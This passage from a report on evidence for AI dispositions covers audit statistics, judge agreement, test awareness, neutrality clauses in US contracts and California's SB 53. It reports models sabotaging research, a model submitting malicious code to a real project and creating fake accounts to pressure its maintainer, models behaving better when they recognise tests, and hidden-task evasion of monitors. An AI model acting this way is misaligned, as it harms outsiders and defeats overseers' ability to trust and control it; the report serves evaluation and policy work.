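The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every case. If it catches only half, the limit for 1,000 runs doubles to about 0.6%. Human review of the flagged transcripts removes false alarms but does not find the cases the judge missed. In the institute's case study, the testers had trouble tuning the judge because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on.

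One way to test whether an audit can detect misconduct is to run it on models trained to misbehave. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on models trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is useful evidence, but with only three saboteurs, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37%. The saboteurs also hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing, so the result is little evidence of whether the audit would catch a model that hides its sabotage.

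### Why repeated runs are not independent

If a model either always misbehaves in a particular scenario or never does, running that scenario 100 times gives no more information than running it once. The table shows the highest rate of misbehavior compatible with 1,000 clean runs, both under this assumption and when all runs are independent. The calculations assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations the claim covers.

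| Scenarios and runs | Limit if all runs are independent | Limit if runs of one scenario always agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 scenarios, 1 run each | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 scenarios, 10 runs each | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10 scenarios, 100 runs each | 0.3% | 26% |
| 1 scenario, 1,000 runs | 0.3% | 95% |

Real tests fall somewhere between the two columns. A test in which no misconduct occurs can't show where, because when every run of every scenario has the same outcome, testers can't tell how much the scenarios differ. They have to use an estimate from a test in which some misconduct occurred.

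Automated audits show this kind of clustering. *Alignment Forecasting*, a 2026 study of how training data affects behaviour, used Petri to run 1,500 audits of each version of a model, with 100 scenarios for each of 15 kinds of failure. The paper acknowledges that its simplest error bars treat the 1,500 results as independent, although the scores cluster by kind of failure. The standard correction is to calculate the error from differences between clusters. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of the institute's publications, lists statistical software for evaluations with nested data of this sort.

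The assumption that scenarios were sampled at random is harder to defend. For the sabotage tests, the institute chose some research topics because early versions of the models had reacted to them in unusual ways. This is a sensible way to find problems, but the resulting rate does not estimate the rate in ordinary research work.

### Stability between runs and between similar scenarios

There are few published figures on how stable the results of staged tests are. The institute's case study doesn't report how consistent its results would be if the test were repeated, or how often judges agree.

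One of the better examples is *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), which tests whether AI agents achieve the outcome a user wants. The researchers ran all 64 tasks three times on each of two models. The standard deviation between repeats ranged from 1.0 to 4.3 points, while the differences the study relies on were mostly 15 points or more. But three repeats give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 4.3 from three results is compatible with a true standard deviation from about 2 to 27.

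The institute has also published two sets of results from a test of whether models attack outsiders when a simulated cybersecurity exercise proves difficult. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. A month later the institute reported rates of 32%, 7% and 0% respectively. The rates look stable, but the two reports may share some runs.

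Adding one sentence to the instructions had a much larger effect. In ten scenarios, the researchers stated explicitly that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the number of runs in which Astra took unsanctioned action fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. The original instructions already listed what the model could attack, and the internet was not on the list, so a careful reader would have understood both versions the same way. A company could report 52% or 8% for nearly the same test, and customers' instructions will vary at least as much as these two versions.

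Different tests of what sounds like the same disposition can also rank models differently. OpenAI concluded from its own alignment evaluations that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but in the institute's test Astra did so several times as often as Sol. Both findings may be correct, because the institute switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and used unusually hard exercises, while OpenAI's conclusion covers a wider range of tests. Readers therefore can't safely assume that a model found less likely to violate restrictions overall is less likely to do so in every setting.

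### How far model judges agree

The measured rate of misconduct can depend on which model judges the transcripts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used three models to identify correct answers to science problems that had been reached by an illegitimate shortcut. Gemini flagged 26.4% of answers, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. A majority of the judges flagged 29.5%, and all three flagged 22.0%. A legal filing that gives such a rate therefore needs to name the judge model. The choice of judge mattered much less for ranking the models being tested, because the study's comparisons between them held up under the most lenient judge.

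A single judge can also score the same item differently each time. *ReFigBench* (2026) tested how well models redraw scientific figures, and had the same judge score 10,000 drawings three times. The intraclass correlation between its scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.89, depending on the system that made the drawings, but no system's average score changed by more than 0.4 points. Recognising sabotage is a different task, but the same inconsistency would matter more there, because one doubtful verdict about a rare and serious event may decide whether a company reports zero such events.

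*MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, cites evidence that AI judges, like the models they score, can vary in their outputs at temperature zero. It also cites evidence that judges have changed their verdicts because of irrelevant background information in the prompt, usually without acknowledging it.

The best practice so far is probably to use several judge models from different companies and publish how far they agree. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) does this for Petri-style audits, reporting agreement between three judge models separately for each behaviour. Its main finding is that the background information given to an automated auditor can affect how much misconduct it draws out. Even perfect agreement between judges would not reveal this problem, because they all read the same transcripts.

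### Models that recognise a test

Forensic psychologists expect some people to fake. A defendant may exaggerate symptoms to avoid a trial, and a parent in a custody dispute may hide them. Many tests therefore have validity scales, sets of items that measure how someone answers rather than the trait being tested. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a widely used questionnaire, has one scale of minor virtues that few people can honestly claim and another of symptoms that even very ill people rarely report. Some memory tests offer two choices for each item. On a 50-item test, a person with no memory of the material would get about 25 right by guessing and would score 15 or lower only about once in 300 attempts, so a score of 15 suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them.

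Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, creates a similar problem. Like the parent in the custody case, a model may behave well because it has noticed the test. A model may also decide that nothing around it is real and do things that it would not do to real people, in which case the test will overstate the danger.

An equivalent of a validity scale would be a signal, collected during the test, that separates runs in which a model behaved as usual from runs in which it adjusted to the test. Psychologists know how often their scales go wrong partly because they have tried them on volunteers told to fake their answers. AI testers would similarly need to try the signal on models known to behave well only when they recognise a test.

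The easiest way to check whether a model suspects a test is to read what it writes. In the institute's case study, a model judge searched each transcript for any mention of a test. The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the testers could not see its reasoning, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that a model has not noticed the test. A mention also doesn't prove that the model acted on its suspicion, since models often raised the possibility and later carried on as though the task were real.

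Testers can also ask the model afterwards whether it was in a test. This measures the model's ability to recognize a test, not whether it was thinking about being tested at the time. They need to ask about real use too, because a model that always answers yes would be right about every test. Souly and colleagues used records of real coding work by the institute's staff as the comparison. They reran the same kinds of task in their simulation and asked models to pick which of two transcripts came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

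That result shows that the simulated computers and users were fairly convincing. But when the sabotage scenarios were compared with ordinary coding, the models could usually tell which was the test, often because the scenarios were more sensitive than everyday work. By April 2026, every model in the larger study could do so reliably when asked. Better simulation may not solve this, because the most dangerous opportunities for a model to misbehave at a company are rare and look unusual even when real.

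Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test could make the measurement less reliable. The remaining runs would come disproportionately from scenarios that looked ordinary, which may offer less incentive for misconduct. A more promising method would be to run each scenario twice, with and without an extra hint that it is a test, and compare the rates of misconduct. If the rates differ, the model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, and a low rate is hard to interpret. Similar rates would not rule out this problem, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

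The error rates of these methods are not yet known for models that feign good behaviour. Testing the methods on the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues used would not reveal those rates, because the saboteurs did not try to appear harmless.

### The July 2026 incident and its replays

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved towards real people during a UK AISI test of its cybersecurity ability, which was not designed to measure misconduct. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests gave models access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be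 anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. The institute's sabotage tests could not have predicted this behavior because they covered earlier models and a different kind of misconduct.

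Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained its behaviour. They replayed the run from just before the model submitted the code, with simulated tools and no internet access. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. For each of ten models, they ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16.

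With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. By the same calculation as for a zero result, this implies a true rate of at least 89%. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays.

The researchers also stopped the task at the same point and questioned the model. With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, yet it attacked just as often when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they acknowledged that an attack would hurt someone. The result depends partly on wording, because the mismatch was clear in only three models when the researchers just asked whether the maintainer was real. This is stronger evidence against relying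 on a model's answers than the questionnaire studies provide, since the questions concerned the action the model was about to take.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". They found 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One such argument was that the computer's clock showed the year 2026, although Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. The researchers hypothesise that training rewards a model for reaching whatever conclusion lets it finish a task, but they had no access to Anthropic's training data.

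The replays measured whether the model would continue an attack it had already planned, in a run the researchers chose because it was the worst. They do not show how often Mythos 5 would start an attack. To measure that, the institute used the later test with 100 simulated exercises, running each two to five times per model. The table gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

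| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
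| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might well attack. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the exercise was unfinished when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process. Opus 5 simulated the surroundings, classified the results and was also one of the models under test. That is a reason to want another judge, although Opus 5 evidently was not lenient towards the other Claude models.

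The later Claude models appear to behave better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more aware that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs while it was working, and 45% of its answers identified the test's purpose when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the later models behave better or are only better at recognising when someone is checking.

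Astra, by contrast, correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overstate what it would do to real people. The researchers still recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. They cite Mythos 5, which said this in July and was wrong, and an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often models expressed this belief during real work inside the company.

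A high rate of misconduct in a staged test deserves more weight than a low one, because misconduct shows that the model will misbehave under at least some conditions, while good behaviour has several possible explanations.

### Training to the test

One of those explanations is that the developer trained the model on cases like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models. When they trained a model on situations resembling a test of misconduct, its score on that test improved, but its results on separate audits did not. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which looked quite unlike the test, reduced misconduct on the test almost to zero.

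The first result resembles practice effects in IQ testing, but on a larger scale, because a developer can train a model on thousands of variations of a test. A retest would not expose the problem, because the trained model would do well every time. A second judge would not expose it either. Testers need new scenarios that differ in kind from anything in the training data, but outsiders usually can't know what that data contains.

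Developers can at least disclose how their tests relate to their training. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and amended it six days later to clarify which alignment tests it had constructed after training the model. The company also added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A test constructed after training provides better evidence than one that existed during training, but this advantage may last for only one model, because a developer that finds faults with a test has good reason to train the next model to avoid them.

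## Neutrality claims in US government contracts

Since July 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, has required US federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that are truthful and politically neutral. Agencies have since begun writing assurances about a model's dispositions into contracts, and a company that breaks one can lose its payment.

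### The order and the budget office's memo

The order sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers must also not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

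The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the principles. This memo, known as M-26-04, is dated 11 December 2025. It requires agencies to request at least four things from anyone selling them an LLM:

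- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises the training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency may ask a vendor for more if its planned use calls for it. The enhanced list includes system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias evaluations. A vendor that has modified another company's model may have to disclose what it changed.

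Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They had to include the contract terms in new solicitations immediately and add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending those contracts. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It lapses after two years unless OMB renews it.

None of the four minimum documents has to contain a test of political bias. A model card usually reports some benchmark scores, but the developer chooses which. Even the enhanced list only suggests a method, comparing answers to pairs of political prompts, and gives no passing score. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the memo requires disclosure but does not rule out any particular model.

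Under the order, a vendor that fails to correct a violation within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay the costs of removing its model. The memo tells agencies to describe the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to take corrective action. The memo identifies these requirements by a cross-reference, which most naturally refers to the two lists of documents. If so, the memo itself makes the paperwork material but leaves open whether the model's neutrality is material too.

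### How agencies have carried it out

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an 8 May letter to its contracting officers, goes further than the memo by attaching a contract clause that makes compliance with the principles themselves a condition of payment. A contractor must "ensure" that, unless a user asks for a particular perspective, the model's responses "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". It must also run documented bias tests, including prompt pairs where feasible, and check each year that the system still complies. If it fails to correct a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation, or terminate the contract.

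Taken literally, the promise about "any viewpoint" cannot be kept. A truthful model asked whether vaccines cause autism will disadvantage the view that they do, as the truth-seeking principle requires. Elsewhere the clause is more moderate. It defines neutrality as not "systematically" favouring a side and requires the contractor to fix only "material instances of systematic bias", but it does not say how large or frequent a difference must be to count as systematic or material. The letter tells officials to put minimum accuracy and performance thresholds in their solicitations, but for bias it calls only for testing and a plan to reduce it. For now, the letter does not cover the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories.

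The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has issued five AI clauses of its own. One requires contractors to support regular monitoring of a system's accuracy and trustworthiness, but the notice announcing the clauses specifies no score for neutrality.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts used across the government, twice changed how much it asked of contractors. Its March 2026 draft required them to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model complied with the principles. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that the June draft dropped this qualifier and required contractors to ensure compliance. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed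 industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

The final version took effect on 19 October. It requires contractors to make only "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments. The government may still run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias. If the government terminates for cause, it can charge the contractor removal costs of up to 25% of the affected order. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

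The Pentagon has come closest to ordering a standard test. In a memo quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his AI office 90 days to establish "benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion". In October the department sent its acquisition leaders guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). OMB, Energy and GSA have published their requirements, but none of them included a passing score.

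### Claims about design and claims about disposition

The neutrality principle combines two claims that need different evidence. The first, that the developer did not intentionally build partisan judgments into the model, is about the developer's conduct. The developer's records can support or refute it, including system prompts, instructions to the people who rated answers during training, rules for selecting data, and employees' messages about any of these. Intent is hard to prove, but courts routinely decide questions about it.

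A claim that a model's outputs are neutral is a claim about a disposition, and internal records cannot establish it, however many there are. As with honesty, someone has to define neutrality and test the model against that definition.

Either claim can be true when the other is false. A developer with no political aims may end up with a slanted model because its training text leans one way or its raters prefer answers they agree with. Another developer may find a slant and train the model towards the centre. The outputs might then be balanced, but someone at the company had to decide where the centre was, which is arguably a political judgment. The order also allows a developer to build in an ideological judgment openly. Vendors may satisfy that part of the principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so a model with a disclosed slant could pass the conduct test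 even though its outputs were not neutral.

GSA's final clause mostly concerns the contractor's conduct, since a contractor can show reasonable efforts with records of what it did. Energy's clause has the contractor make a claim about its conduct, by warranting that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual outputs, and a claim about the model's disposition, by promising neutral default responses.

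A reseller is badly placed to make either claim because it usually has no access to the developer's records and cannot retrain the model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) argued that companies that integrate or use someone else's model cannot generally guarantee its neutrality. M-26-04 acknowledges that such vendors have less information, but Energy's clause applies to subcontractors at every tier.

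### How developers measure political bias

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025. They defined bias differently, and each used one of its own models as the judge.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposite sides. One might be for an essay supporting stricter gun laws and the other for an essay opposing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model had helped both sides with similar depth, evidence and willingness. It also recorded refusals and whether answers acknowledged the opposing view. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

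If each pair counts as an independent observation, the 95% margin of error on a score of 95% is about 1.2 points. But each topic has nine pairs, and if a model always treated those nine alike, the margin would be about 3.5 points. The top four scores would then fall within the margin around Opus 4.1's. Some models also ran with a system prompt and others without, which Anthropic warned could affect the comparison.

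Anthropic checked its judge against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of verdicts, whereas human raters agreed with one another 85% of the time. Much of the agreement between the two judges could be due to chance, because most of the pairs were even-handed. Two judges who each called 90% of pairs even-handed, roughly the average for the six models, would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). On that assumption, 92% is a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

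OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models with five questions on each of about 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

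The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in 100 is political, 0.01% of all responses equals 1% of the political ones. An agency that answers the public's questions about immigration law would care about the rate among political responses.

### Why other tests rank the models differently

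Two outside tests ranked AI models differently on political slant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), showed about 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and asked which way the answers leaned. Promptfoo, a software-testing company, asked four models how far they agreed with 2,500 political statements in *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It used AI judges to place the replies on a scale from right to left, and all four models scored left of centre.

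| Developer | Anthropic's test: equal help for both sides | Westwood and colleagues: slant that readers perceived | Promptfoo: position on political statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Highest score | Least slanted | Third closest to the centre |
| xAI | Second | Second most left-leaning | Second closest |
| Anthropic | Third and fourth | In between | Closest |
| OpenAI | Fifth | Most left-leaning | Furthest left |

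Some of the disagreement comes from testing different versions of the models, but the tests also define neutrality differently. A model could write equally good essays for and against gun control, and so do well on Anthropic's test, yet lean left when asked a neutral question about guns. That may partly explain xAI's results. The definition matters even within Anthropic's test, because Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, although their even-handedness scores differed by one point.

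The answer format also affects the result. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models answered a popular political quiz differently when forced to pick an option than when allowed to reply freely. Scoring matters too, because Promptfoo's scale rewards a model that declines to take sides, whereas OpenAI's rubric may penalise the same reply as an unjustified refusal. As in personality questionnaires, wording also changes the answers. A charged question tests whether a model resists the user's framing, while a neutral one tests its default position.

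Using human raters avoids the risk of having a model judge related models, but their ratings measure how slanted an answer seems. If the facts on some question favour one party, an accurate answer may seem slanted to the other party's voters. Training a model to appear neutral to everyone could therefore make it less truthful, bringing it closer to the order's principle on neutrality but further from its principle on truthfulness.

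All these models are now out of date, and their successors may rank differently. But neutrality can still be defined in different ways, so a vendor allowed to choose its own test can probably find one on which its model does well.

### When a false assurance breaks the law

Beyond losing the contract, a contractor's main risk is liability under the False Claims Act, which covers any company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government or knowingly makes a false statement material to one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

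An invoice can be fraudulent even if it doesn't repeat the contractor's assurance. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a request for payment can be fraudulent if it makes specific statements about the goods or services but fails to disclose a violation of a material requirement. The clinic in that case had billed for counselling by staff who lacked the required qualifications. A false statement made to win a contract can also make later claims for payment under that contract fraudulent.

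Under *Escobar*, an agency's statement that a requirement is material is relevant but does not decide the matter. If the government keeps paying when it knows that a requirement has been violated, that is strong evidence that the requirement is not material. A contractor would therefore have a good defence, despite the clause, if it gave the Energy Department a bias report showing a clear lean and the department kept using the model.

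Falsity is the larger obstacle. To show that "this model is neutral" was false, the government would have to persuade a court to adopt a definition of neutrality, and the contractor would call an expert who preferred another. Courts disagree about whether conflicting expert opinions can prove a claim false. In *United States v. AseraCare* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a hospice company's certification that patients were terminally ill was not false merely because another doctor disagreed. The government had to show an objective falsehood, for example that the certifying doctor did not believe the patient was terminally ill. Another appeals court rejected that rule in *Druding v. Care Alternatives* (2020) and allowed a jury to consider conflicting medical opinions. Those doctors at least shared a definition of terminal illness, a life expectancy of six months or less, while experts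 on political bias have no shared definition of neutrality.

A vague contract term does not protect a company that privately believes its claim is false. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), pharmacies accused of overstating their "usual and customary" prices argued that the phrase was open to interpretation. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the pharmacies' own beliefs were what mattered. A vendor would face serious legal risk if its own tests showed a consistent lean and it then assured an agency that it had found none.

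Specific statements are much easier to prove false than broad ones. If a contractor writes that it ran 1,000 prompt pairs and found no difference above 2 points, the government can check that against the contractor's logs. It can also check a statement that no system prompt contains an instruction to favour a party. The government would therefore get more legal protection from narrow claims about tests and conduct than from a broad promise of neutrality.

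### Arguments about the policy

The order justifies the policy by citing incidents in which models distorted their answers. One image generator changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and another model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people while agreeing to do so for other races. The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI products but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. That is a reasonable position for a buyer, because officials will use these models to summarise evidence and answer the public, and a consistent slant in either direction would be a defect. The disclosure rules also give agencies information about system prompts and filters that vendors might otherwise withhold.

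Critics mostly accept that agencies should test for bias but object to the standard. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations called the requirement in GSA's June draft technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse, since an administration could press developers to change their models by threatening to find them biased. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reported that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, greeted GSA's later retreat with "Hallelujah". The order invites suspicion of partisanship because the only dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion". M-26-04 restates the principle without that example.

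The objection to vague terms is convincing, and it applies to any administration that inherits the clauses. But it supports defining neutrality by a published test with a stated margin of error at least as much as it supports dropping the requirement.

Publishing the test, however, would make it easier for developers to train their models to pass it. GSA's June draft would have let the government keep its benchmarks secret unless it cited the results against a contractor. But if the test is secret, a company cannot know in advance what it is promising, and outsiders cannot check whether officials chose questions to favour their own side. An agency could reduce both problems by publishing its definition, scoring rules and sample questions, keeping the actual questions private until after each round of testing, and having people from both parties help write them.

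## Risk reports under California's SB 53

Federal agencies can demand assurances about a model because they are buying it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, goes further. It prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making certain false statements to anyone about how dangerous those models are. Anthropic's risk reports are a good test of what such a law can require, because they explain at length why the company thinks its models have no dangerous tendencies.

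### What the act requires

The act applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large ones, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

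- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A developer can assess the risk of weapons help largely by testing what a model can do, but the other two risks also depend on what the model tends to do.

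A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The public cannot obtain the summaries sent to the office under the state's public records law.

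Section 22757.12(e) bars frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" claims about how much catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. On its face, the ban also covers voluntary reports and blog posts, because it is not limited to documents the act requires.

SB 53 makes an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Unlike the False Claims Act, it does not require proof of knowledge or recklessness. Both conditions of the exception must hold, so a sincere but unreasonable belief does not protect a developer. The quality of a measurement could therefore decide a case. If a company honestly believes its model is safe because of a test that could not have detected the danger, it would meet the good-faith condition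 but perhaps not the reasonableness condition. The act does not define "reasonable", so a court would have to decide how much testing a careful developer would have done.

The claim "This model is honest" would usually fall outside the ban, because few lies a chatbot might tell could contribute to 50 deaths. The claim "This model does not deceive the staff who oversee it" is much closer to being covered, because the definition lists evading the developer's control as one way a model could cause a catastrophe.

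The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that made a false statement would break the law without facing this penalty. Late amendments added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. An earlier draft, described in another Assembly analysis, would have required developers to have annual outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not require them.

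Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* shows the section as it stood at the start of 2026, with the same wording as the enacted bill. Any enforcement action would be recent, so a court has probably not interpreted the exception yet. The wording may also change, since the state's Department of Technology has to recommend by January 2027 whether to update the main definitions. The act also gives way to any federal law that preempts it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought one proposal for such a law, a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

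### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its own safety policy. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". Anthropic said the report might meet some regulatory requirements but was not designed to meet all of them, and that the company handles its duties under SB 53 in separate documents.

Anthropic also noted in a footnote that it was using "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, which are far larger than the 50 deaths or injuries in the statute. A company could be right that its models are very unlikely to destabilise the world and still have a model that might well contribute to a cyberattack costing $1 billion. The footnote makes the usage clear to a careful reader, but someone who quoted the rating without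 it could easily apply the rating to the wrong kind of harm.

### The argument of the April 2026 update

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a separate risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and revised it three days later. The assessment, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), examines whether the model, working with little supervision inside an organisation, might do something that greatly raised the risk of later harm, such as falsifying the results of safety research or copying itself to an outside server. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

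For such harm to occur, the model must attempt it and the attempt must succeed. Most of the argument concerns the attempt, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Earlier Claude models showed no sign of dangerous hidden goals in wide use, and Anthropic trained Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way. The company gave this less weight than before, because the new model was so much more capable.
2. Checks on the training found nothing likely to teach the model to seek power. A monitor also reliably caught about 90% of a set of known tricks by which models cheat in training.
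3. The model is bad at keeping secrets. In one test of whether it could complete a hidden task while reasoning at length, it succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time. Earlier models had managed about 0%.
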